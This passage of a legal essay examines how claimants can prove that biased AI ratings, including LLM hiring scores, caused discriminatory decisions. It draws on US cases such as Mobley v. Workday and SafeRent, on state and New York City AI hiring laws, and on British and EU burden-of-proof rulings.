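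A footnote in *Staub* helps a little if the claimant can show that the firm knew its tool was skewed. It gives the traditional tort rule that a person intends a result if he wants it or believes it is substantially certain to follow. A firm that has read an audit showing a penalty on Bangladeshi names may be close to certain that some Bangladeshi applicants will lose interviews. But the claimant must also prove a discriminatory reason. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A firm that keeps a biased tool because it is cheap seems to act "in spite of" the harm. One law review proposal would treat an employer's failure to audit and correct its hiring software as initial evidence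 of intent, but that would be a new doctrine.

Scholars also disagree about whether the vendor is liable. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a company supplying screening software can be directly liable as the employer's agent, because Title VII's definition of "employer" includes "any agent". Under his "decisional weight" test, the vendor is an agent if recruiters can reject a recommendation but almost never do, because the recommendation then carries the same weight as an automatic rejection. The vendor is not an agent if recruiters treat the recommendation as one input among several. Chang relies on *Staub* for the point that a person's approval does not cancel a biased input that drove the decision.

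The agent in this argument is the software company, despite the essay's title. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the summary of common law that Chang relies on, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. The theory also doesn't cover an employer who downloads an open model and runs it without a vendor, because the model's publisher hasn't agreed to act on the employer's behalf. And although the theory allows more parties to be held liable, it doesn't establish a motive. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Chang's model case, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the agency theory.

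*Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Kim thinks discrimination law should in principle apply equally to people and algorithms, but that its designers had human deciders in mind and it is hard to apply to automated systems. According to Páez (2021), proving that someone deliberately trained an algorithm to be biased takes either direct evidence that the employer classified people by a protected trait or circumstantial evidence that discrimination was the main cause of the decision.

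Under current law, the sceptics have the stronger argument where nobody wrote a biased instruction. Claimants therefore often turn to disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of motive. *Staub*'s reasoning about multiple causes is still useful there, because a recruiter's judgement and a skewed rating can both have caused the same rejections.

### How much of the decision must belong to the AI?

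Several states and New York City now have their own rules on AI in hiring, and each describes how large a part the AI must play for them to apply. If Paul reads the CV as well as the rating, Nadia's position under each law would be roughly as follows.

| Law | The AI's part in the decision | Nadia's rating, if Paul also read her CV |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | It must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Outside the law unless the rating outweighed every other criterion or overruled a conclusion |
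| California employment regulations, since October 2025 | The system makes the decision or "facilitates" a human one | Covered |
| California privacy regulations, from January 2027 | It must "substantially replace" human decision-making | Outside, if Paul understood the output, weighed other information and could decide otherwise |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | No minimum share, but the employer's use of AI must have a discriminatory effect | Covered, if she can show the effect |
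| Colorado, from January 2027 | The output must "materially influence" the decision | Probably covered, unless the firm shows that the rating played a minor part |

The California employment regulations and the Illinois amendment deal with discrimination itself, so even if their threshold is low, the claimant must still prove that the AI did some harm. Chang points out that the California employment regulations also count anyone who carries out a traditional employer's function on its behalf as the employer's agent, even if they do so partly through an automated system. The New York law, the California privacy regulations and most of the Colorado law instead determine which organisations have to test, disclose or explain their tools. An employer that falls outside them can still be liable for discrimination, but a claimant may have much less information to support a claim.

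The two sets of California regulations are easy to confuse, and an employer could fall under one but not the other. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that under the privacy regulations, a business avoids the rules on automated decisions if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Paul might formally meet that test while following the ratings nearly every time.

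### New York's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the proportion of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that scores above the median, then divides each proportion by the highest one. The law sets no minimum for the resulting ratios.

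Such an audit could easily miss what happened to Nadia. It counts Bangladeshi applicants as Asian, so the average for that wider group may hide a penalty on their names. A fall from 74 to 61 would register only if the median lay between the two. The auditor also examines only the actual applicants, and cannot separate the effect of a name from a difference in experience without a counterfactual audit.

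The law's definition of a covered tool has probably done more to limit its reach. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted "substantially assist or replace" to cover only an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. Paul's firm could say that its recruiters consider the rating alongside experience, qualifications and the covering letter, and give none of these the most weight. Without written weights, this would be hard to disprove. The firm itself assesses whether the law covers its tool, and need not send that assessment to anyone.

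There is little public evidence of compliance. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and reported that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

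Neither study counted the employers that relied on human involvement to stay outside the law, so their number is unknown. But relying on it could hurt an employer in a later discrimination case. A memo concluding that the rating was one criterion, but not the one given the most weight, would take Paul's firm outside Local Law 144. The same memo would be good evidence that the rating carried some weight, which is most of what a motivating-factor claim requires for the second link.

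### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's 2024 Act, which covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay that date, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave it as the deadline.

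Under the new definition, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The statute lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can affect the outcome. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), this might be a lower threshold than the old one.

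The legislature left the meaning of *de minimis* to the state's attorney general, who must adopt rules before January. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is *de minimis* only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, a factor is *de minimis* if it is not a "substantial factor", which can happen when other information played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 brings back "substantial factor", a phrase the legislature had just removed. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the department chose Standard 2 in its draft of 6 October.

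Both versions contain a presumption that is unusually helpful to someone in Nadia's position. If the decider reviewed a score or recommendation about her and the decision was consistent with it, the output is presumed to have materially influenced the decision unless the firm shows otherwise.

Crenshaw objects that this "conflates correlation with causation", since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. He is right, but a presumption only settles who must produce the evidence, and the firm has the records of what Paul opened and when, while Nadia has a rejection email. The wording is weak for a different reason. A rejection is clearly consistent with a recommendation to reject, but it is less clear whether it is consistent with a score of 61 out of 100 when the firm has no cut-off.

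The more serious difficulty is that the firm can defend itself with evidence that doesn't rule out the rating's influence. Under Standard 2 it can point to Paul's independent review of substantial information, his expertise and his authority to decide, but all of these could be true of a recruiter who was still swayed by the rating. *Staub* is stricter, because an investigation clears the employer only if the decision was justified without the biased report. Standard 1 included a better kind of evidence, a judgement that the decider recorded before seeing the output. Crenshaw describes the October draft as accepting "other contemporaneous evidence", which may include such a record.

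The Act excludes tools that only summarise, but the exclusion does not cover a summary containing a recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. The August proposal defined an inference to include any opinion or characterisation, so the exclusion would cover the factual sentences about Nadia's nine years in payroll but probably not the remark that she "may need support in a leadership role".

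Nadia could not sue under the Act because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the firm sixty days to fix the violation. She could sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The Act divides fault between the firm and the software's developer, and makes the developer liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision. So the developer has a reason to argue that Paul decided for himself, while the firm has a reason to argue that he followed the tool.

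If the tool materially influenced the decision, the firm must also tell a rejected applicant within thirty days what role it played. A notice saying that the rating helped Paul choose would give Nadia evidence of the second link before she files anything. If the firm sends no notice, it takes the position that the rating did not materially influence the decision, and it may later have to prove that from Paul's records.

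## How US courts have treated scores and recommendations used by human deciders

No US court appears to have weighed evidence and decided whether an LLM-based tool's output caused a discriminatory decision. The rulings so far concern older scoring software or allegations not yet tested at trial. They are still relevant to Nadia's case because the defendants keep arguing, as her firm will, that a person made the decision.

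How much a ruling establishes depends on the stage of the lawsuit. On a *motion to dismiss*, which is usually the defendant's first step, the judge treats the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim. At trial the claimant has to prove them. In 2019 a judge in Connecticut refused to dismiss a discrimination case against a tenant-screening company, and in 2023, after a trial, the same judge rejected the discrimination claims.

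### Mobley v. Workday: a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 onwards he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, which supplies personnel software to many large employers, and that every one turned him down. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working on contract, and he says its requirements matched the work he was doing. For another, at the insurer Unum, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

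Workday argued that employment discrimination laws do not cover it because a software vendor is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The ADEA and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), like Title VII, count an employer's agent as an employer. She held that an outside company can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this happened. He alleged that Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' own criteria.

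Lin gave a spreadsheet program as an example of software whose maker would not be liable as an agent. If an employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over forty, the maker has taken no part in choosing whom to hire. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers using it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable in that case unless agents could be.

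An LLM rating like Nadia's is closer to the software Mobley described than to a spreadsheet. Her firm may have written the prompt, but the prompt did not specify how much a treasurer's post at a women's association should count towards leadership.

On causation, Lin found it plausible from the circumstances that Workday's software was rejecting Mobley automatically for something other than his qualifications, such as a protected trait. He had failed at the screening stage more than a hundred times, in many industries, for jobs he was allegedly qualified to do, and the employers all used Workday. Some rejections arrived in the middle of the night. He also alleged that Workday trained its tools on biased data, and he cited research on biased algorithms and a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after it disadvantaged women. The software could have inferred his race from his degree from Morehouse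 College, a historically Black men's college, and his age from his graduation in 1995.

The 1:50 a.m. email is good evidence that nobody read the application, in which case the second link, from the software's output to the rejection, is automatic. It is weak evidence of race or age discrimination, since the software may have applied a lawful rule, such as a required licence. Most of the evidence for the first link, from race or age to the software's output, therefore has to come from the hundred rejections, and their weight depends on an ordinary applicant's chances. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which they took from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. If each application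 were an independent draw at those odds, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail a hundred times in a row. If the chance for the jobs Mobley wanted was nearer one in a hundred, more than a third of applicants would. On a motion to dismiss, a judge doesn't need to know which figure is right.

An applicant with one rejection can't draw this inference. Lin distinguished an earlier case in which an Uber driver asked the court to infer a disparity from his own dismissal, because a single data point can't show a disparity. Nadia also has only one rejection, and if Paul sent it at eleven in the morning, its timing doesn't help her either. She would need the outcomes of other applicants, or research on similar tools, which Lin accepted as support for an inference of causation.

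Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley argued only that Workday knew about the effects of its tools and alleged nothing to suggest that it intended them. She allowed him to seek to restore these claims if discovery produces evidence of intent. She also dismissed a California claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination, because Mobley, who sued only Workday, had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated.

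### Common proof, whatever weight employers gave the ratings

Under the ADEA, people who are "similarly situated" to a claimant can opt in to the suit as a *collective*. Workday argued that its customers used its features in too many different ways for any group of applicants to share a case. On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed a nationwide collective of applicants aged forty and over to go ahead (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). In her view, the central question was whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over forty. She held that the same evidence would answer that question for every applicant, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

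The order describes one tool, Candidate Skills Match, more fully than the others. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or the software can't produce a score. Customers can turn it off. Workday calls it artificial intelligence, but the ruling did not depend on whether it contains an LLM.

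Lin could set aside the weight that employers gave the ratings because she described the alleged injury as having to compete on unequal footing. Under the law of standing, the rules on who has enough at stake to sue, an applicant seeking an order to stop the practice need not show that she was qualified, that she lost the job, or that she would otherwise have got it. On this view, a skewed rating that reaches a recruiter already harms the applicant, even if the recruiter might have ignored it, so the second link hardly matters until the court considers damages. Lin suggested that a trial could first settle liability and an injunction for the whole group and then decide damages person by person.

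This reasoning has a weak point on causation. As Lin herself noted, a disparate-impact claimant must show that the practice caused the disparity. Workday's data can reveal a disparity in the ratings. But if the disparity is in interviews or jobs, someone has to show that recruiters acted on the ratings, and recruiters at one company may have followed them while those at another never looked. Lin treated the influence of employers' own preferences as a further question for common evidence, and left Workday's evidence on it for a later stage. She compared the case to one against the retailer Costco, where nationwide promotion figures could support a claim even though some regions showed no discrimination. Combined figures are more convincing for the regions of one company than for thousands of unconnected employers.

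Workday also argued that it makes no recommendations, so a collective of people "denied employment recommendations" had no members. Lin pointed to its website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to the skills match. An applicant rated "low" could count as someone the software had declined to recommend. She did not decide whether "fair" or "good" would count too, and told the parties to work out which rank, score or grouping amounts to a recommendation. She limited the collective to applicants whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, if the result reached the employer or was an automatic rejection. She excluded applicants whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had picked.

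Where the line between ratings is drawn affects what the statistics can show. Suppose older applicants mostly drop from "strong" to "good". A line between "fair" and "low" would miss the whole effect. But if recruiters interview "good" and "strong" applicants at the same rate, nobody has lost an interview because of the drop. To answer the causal question, the line has to be where recruiters start behaving differently, which can be found only from the employers' records. Nadia's 61 raises the same problem because her firm has no official cut-off.

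The May 2025 ruling required little proof. Lin described the standard at this first step as close to plausibility. The ruling allowed notices to go out to possible members of the collective, which Workday could ask her to break up once the parties had exchanged evidence.

### The 2026 rulings and the fight over the class

On 6 March 2026 Lin held, contrary to the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Workday relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin answered that her own district's pro-applicant ruling in 2017 had not depended on deference, and that she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive without deferring to it.

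She also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who had alleged no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Three weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new complaint, alleging that the tools take in employment gaps and patterns of medical leave that often accompany illnesses such as cancer. On 22 June Lin allowed the claim to proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The new complaint supplied a mechanism for the first link, from the trait through a proxy to the output. Nadia could describe her career break in the same way. In the June ruling Lin also allowed claims under California law from applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

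Workday has maintained throughout that its customers make the decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that customers keep "full control and human oversight" and that its tools make no hiring decisions and were not trained to use or identify protected traits.

The case now centres on that position. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the suit as a class action, and on 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) is a problem for both sides. The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, but it also recognised that a biased test given to every applicant could support a class. Mobley's side will say that Workday's ratings are such a test,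 and Workday will say that thousands of recruiters had discretion over how to use them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. This is a serious objection, because being scored is a condition of membership. But applicants cannot see their scores, and Lin noted in 2025 that Workday can tell which customers have switched on AI features and, if a customer consents, look up an applicant's skills-match result.

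Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the age claim lacks statistical evidence for the first link. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.

Workday compares the outcomes in the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and to nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs report rejection or silence from both groups. Comparing decisions made with and without the tool is the right way to test the second link, but these declarations can't be used that way because most job applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections have had more of them than most. A useful test would compare the interview rates of older and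 younger applicants at both groups of employers. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Suing the employer instead

Arshon Harper sued the employer rather than the software supplier. In August 2025 he filed a case against the broadcaster Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan, without a lawyer. He is Black, and says he applied for about 150 technology jobs at the company and got one interview. He alleges that its applicant-tracking software, supplied by iCIMS, marked him down using proxies for race such as his postcode and where he had studied and worked. The court appears not to have ruled on causation in *Harper v. Sirius XM*.

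Harper sued the employer, so he doesn't need the agency theory. Sirius XM is responsible for its hiring decisions whether a recruiter or a program rejected him. He has more rejections than Mobley, but they are weaker evidence. A hundred rejections from unconnected employers are roughly independent events, whereas the same recruiters at Sirius XM may have seen the same gap in his CV 150 times, or remembered him.

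### The same flag, two defendants

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or look after himself. Her Connecticut landlord screened him with CrimSAFE, which searches criminal records and tells landlords whether any meet set criteria. CrimSAFE flagged a dropped shoplifting charge, and the landlord turned him down. Arroyo and a local charity sued the supplier in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, arguing among other things that the product had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants.

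CoreLogic argued that the landlord had made the decision. Judge Vanessa Bryant rejected that argument in 2019, when she had only the plaintiffs' allegations to consider. They alleged that the landlord's staff received a result without the details behind it, and that CoreLogic advertised the product as sparing staff the work of interpreting records. In 2023, after a trial, she accepted CoreLogic's argument, finding that the landlord had chosen which kinds of offence, and how old, would trigger a flag, and decided what to do when one appeared. The discrimination claims failed, although she found for Arroyo on a separate claim about access to her son's file. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit.

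The 2023 finding is more about responsibility than about cause. Mikhail would presumably have moved in if CrimSAFE had flagged nothing, so the flag was a but-for cause of the refusal. CoreLogic avoided liability because the judge attributed the decision to the landlord. A landlord or employer cannot use that defence for itself. Workday may be able to defend itself fully by showing that its customers make the decisions, but Nadia's firm needs to show more than that its recruiter, Paul, decided, because it is responsible for both him and the tool it gave him. If Nadia sues the firm, evidence that it wrote the prompt and chose the threshold ties the rating more closely to the defendant, but if she sues the software company, the same evidence helps the defendant.

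The vendor fared worse in *Louis v. SafeRent*. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic's tenant-screening business, scored her at 324 and recommended declining her. She offered references showing a long record of paying her rent, but the management company replied that it could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She and another tenant alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it counted unrelated debts and ignored vouchers, which cover much of the rent.

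In July 2023, the month of Bryant's trial ruling, Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the main housing discrimination claims against SafeRent. The tenants had alleged that SafeRent designed the score and that landlords could not see how it weighed an applicant's history. Landlords using CrimSAFE picked which offences to screen for, but a landlord who sets a minimum SafeRent score doesn't choose what goes into the score. An LLM rating is like SafeRent's score in this respect, because even the person who wrote the prompt cannot see why the output was 61 rather than 74.

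No court ruled on whether the tenants' allegations were true, because SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing. In November 2024 the court approved a payment of over $2 million. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not show landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers, unless an independent body had validated the score. This remedy acts on the second link, since landlords can still look at an applicant's records but no longer see a score or recommendation beside them.

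### A judge's word that the score made no difference

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a judge's use of a risk assessment in sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included charts from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, and they showed a high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk assessment, which he said suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

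Loomis brought a due process claim, not a claim under a discrimination statute, but one of his arguments had the same two links. COMPAS uses sex to calculate its score, and the judge considered the score at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex.

That answer overlooks how sex could affect the sentence through the program's score. If being a man raised the defendant's score, and the score helped send him to prison, then his sex contributed to the sentence whether or not the judge considered it. The court looked for sex in the judge's reasoning, when it could only have entered through the score. Similarly, a recruiter who has never considered an applicant's ethnicity can honestly deny relying on it, even if it influenced the LLM's recommendation.

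The court had better grounds on the second link. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. His statement alone is weak evidence, because he had already seen the charts. But he had also given his other reasons at the original hearing, before anyone challenged the score. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a risk score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required sentencing reports that contain a risk score to carry written warnings about its limits.

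### What counted as evidence of cause

| Case | Output and decider | Stage | What persuaded or failed to persuade the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Risk score; a judge | Appeal, on the sentencing record | The judge's other reasons, and his word that the sentence would have been the same, counted against the score as the cause |
| *CoreLogic* | Criminal-record flag; a landlord | Findings after trial; appealed | The landlord's control of the criteria and the response defeated the claim against the vendor |
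| *SafeRent* | Score and recommendation; a management company | Pleadings, then settlement | The vendor's control of the scoring was enough to go ahead |
| *Mobley* | Skills match and other ratings; recruiters at many employers | Pleadings and provisional certification | The number and timing of rejections, and Workday's own advertising, were enough to go ahead |
| *Harper* | Applicant-tracking software; one employer | Complaint | Apparently no ruling yet |

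The claimants who survived a motion to dismiss relied on information an outsider can collect, such as emails, rejection times and sales material. Vendors that market their products as a way to save staff from reading applications have had trouble arguing in court that the staff make all the decisions. In both cases that reached a fuller record, the claimant lost because of evidence from the people who had used the tool. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and neither court had figures on how often those users had departed from the tool's output.

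Paul will probably testify, like Loomis's judge, that he would have made the same decision anyway. He gave his reason, "not enough management experience", at the time, which helps the firm, but he had already read a summary that cast doubt on Nadia as a leader. Her lawyer should ask how many applicants rated below 70 he has interviewed and how many rated above 70 he has rejected.

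## Proving causation under European and British law

In a US court, the burden of proving causation would stay with Nadia throughout the case. Under European Union (EU) law, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Article 8 of the EU's Race Directive (2000) contains this rule, and the directives on sex equality and on equal treatment at work have close equivalents. Britain adopted the rule as a member state and kept it after leaving, in section 136 of the *Equality Act 2010*.

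The EU directive on race applies to jobs, housing, services and social benefits, but EU law on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation is largely limited to work. A tenant who thinks a landlord's LLM rated her lower because of her age therefore has to rely on national law.

### What shifts the burden

In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court explained the rule in two stages. The claimant must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place if the employer had no adequate explanation. At this stage, the tribunal considers evidence from both sides but ignores the employer's explanation. If the claimant does so, the employer must then show that the protected trait played no part in its reasons. This burden is heavier than a US employer's under *McDonnell Douglas*, where the claimant has to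 discredit the employer's stated reason.

The Court justified the shift by noting that the employer holds the information about its own reasons. That argument is even stronger when the employer also controls the prompt, the ratings and the record of what each recruiter opened.

But a claimant has to get past the first stage, and Mr Efobi did not. He was a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications who made more than 30 unsuccessful applications for management and IT jobs at Royal Mail. Royal Mail called no witness who had dealt with any of them. Thompsons' *No shifting burden* explains that he still lost because he had no evidence of the race or national origin of the people who got the jobs. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from the lack of witnesses.

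Nadia could lose in the same way if she can show only that she is of Bangladeshi origin and that Paul rejected her. British courts treat a difference in ethnicity and a difference in treatment as showing only that discrimination is possible. She would need something more, such as a counterfactual audit in which her rating rises from 61 to 74 under an English name. Paul saw the rating and decided in line with it, so a tribunal could conclude that the lower rating contributed to the rejection.

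The firm would then have to disprove the second link or show that her ethnicity did not affect the rating. Paul can testify about his own reasons, but he does not know why the model produced a 61. If the firm never tested the tool and Paul made no notes before seeing the rating, the firm has little evidence on either point.

### An innocent recruiter and a biased rating

Direct discrimination in Britain means treating someone less favourably "because of" a protected trait. It requires no hostile motive, and the bias can be subconscious. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) criticise computer scientists and lawyers for assuming that the American difficulty of proving an algorithm's intent also applies in Britain.

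The outcome can also depend on whose reasons the tribunal examines. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), an insurer ended the contract of a consultant doctor in her seventies after a manager relied on what colleagues had told him about her work. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal should examine only the manager's reasons for that decision. If a colleague had given a biased account because of the doctor's age, the doctor could challenge that act separately and claim for the resulting loss of her contract. This partly serves the same purpose as the US cat's paw rule, but it also depends on finding a biased person. Nadia's firm would say that Paul had no bias and that an LLM is not a colleague.

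She could reply that the firm had already treated her less favourably when its software gave her a lower rating. *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) offers some support. The council let people of pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. It wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, without requiring evidence that the council's officers were prejudiced, because the council's criterion matched sex exactly.

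Sargeant and Magnusson call such a criterion an exact proxy. A model that lowers ratings for a Bangladeshi name may be using something close to one, though it is harder to identify the criterion the model applied. Career breaks are not an exact proxy for sex, since some men take them and many women don't. No British court appears to have decided whether an unexplained penalty in an LLM's rating is direct discrimination by the firm that uses it. A claimant could reasonably argue that it is, but would be unwise to rely on that argument alone.

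### Opaque systems and silent employers

Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) help claimants who cannot see how a decision came about. The older ruling, *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), concerned a Danish company that added individual supplements to basic pay for qualities such as mobility and training. A woman could not tell why a man in the same grade earned more. Her union could show only that men earned more on average in the grades of the two women it represented.

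The Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. Requiring the women to prove more would have left them without effective protection.

The ruling would fit well if a firm used LLM summaries of performance reviews to set bonuses and women received smaller ones. The company might reply that a manager read each summary and chose the amount, but if the manager can't explain how the summary affected the figure, the system is still not transparent. *Danfoss* is a pay case, so a claimant would have to extend it to hiring by analogy. It also requires a known difference between groups. An employee's union may be able to work out average pay, but a rejected applicant like Nadia rarely knows who else applied.

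The second ruling, the CJEU's *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), deals with that ignorance. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, applied twice to a German company that wanted an experienced software developer. It rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. The company also refused her request to see the file of the person it had hired.

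The Court held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But in deciding whether to presume discrimination, a court can consider a refusal to grant *any* access, a failure to interview someone whose qualifications nobody disputes, and, if national law allows them, statistics. The German court then had to weigh these facts, and it dismissed her claim in 2013.

Nadia may therefore want to ask the firm in writing whether an LLM rated her, what it wrote, and whether Paul saw it. A complete refusal would be a fact she could use to support an inference of discrimination, particularly if the firm accepts that she met the advertised requirements. The inference would be weaker if the firm answered "we use AI tools, but a recruiter makes every decision", because it would have disclosed something.

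### Not having to explain the gap

To prove indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, the claimant must show that a *provision, criterion or practice* puts people who share her trait at a particular disadvantage, and that it puts her at that disadvantage too. The employer can defend the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) decided how much a claimant must explain about the cause of a disparity. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion to certain grades. According to the judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), a 2010 report found that the pass rate of ethnic-minority candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and that of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the younger candidates'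 rate. The likelihood of either difference arising by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew why the differences existed, and the Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to find out.

The Court unanimously disagreed. Claimants must show a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves, but they don't have to show why the practice has that effect. This helps claimants when the practice involves an LLM, since even its developer may be unable to explain why it rates one group lower. If Nadia defines the practice as showing recruiters a rating before they decide, she needs evidence that it leads to fewer interviews for women or for Bangladeshi applicants, but she doesn't need to identify the words in their CVs that lowered the ratings.

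*Essop* still requires the second link. Nobody who failed the test in that case could be promoted, whereas Paul can interview someone rated 61. If the gap between men's and women's interview rates was just as wide before the firm bought the software, the ratings probably did not cause it, although the recruiters' own criteria may then be open to challenge. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, warned that a correlation is not the same as a causal link. The firm's figures would have to show that interviews follow the ratings, or that the gap widened when the ratings arrived.

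The Home Office also worried that undeserving claimants would benefit from the claims of others. Lady Hale answered that an employer may show that the practice did not harm a particular person, for example because he failed to prepare for the test or never turned up. Nadia's firm would argue that her lack of management experience is a similar reason. That argument works only if Paul would have rejected her without the rating. If the model lowered the rating partly because of her career break, the reason he gave may be the same disadvantage described differently.

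The same judgment covers a second case that is closer to the career-break problem. Mr Naeem, an imam working as a prison chaplain, earned less because pay rose with length of service and the Prison Service had only begun putting Muslim chaplains on salaries in 2002. The Court of Appeal thought the reason for the gap had to be peculiar to Muslims. The Supreme Court disagreed, observing that taking the larger share of caring responsibilities is not peculiar to womanhood either. Mr Naeem still lost, because the tribunal had found the pay scheme justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter scale. A firm that can show its ratings predict good managers might defeat Nadia's claim in the same way, even after she has proved both links.

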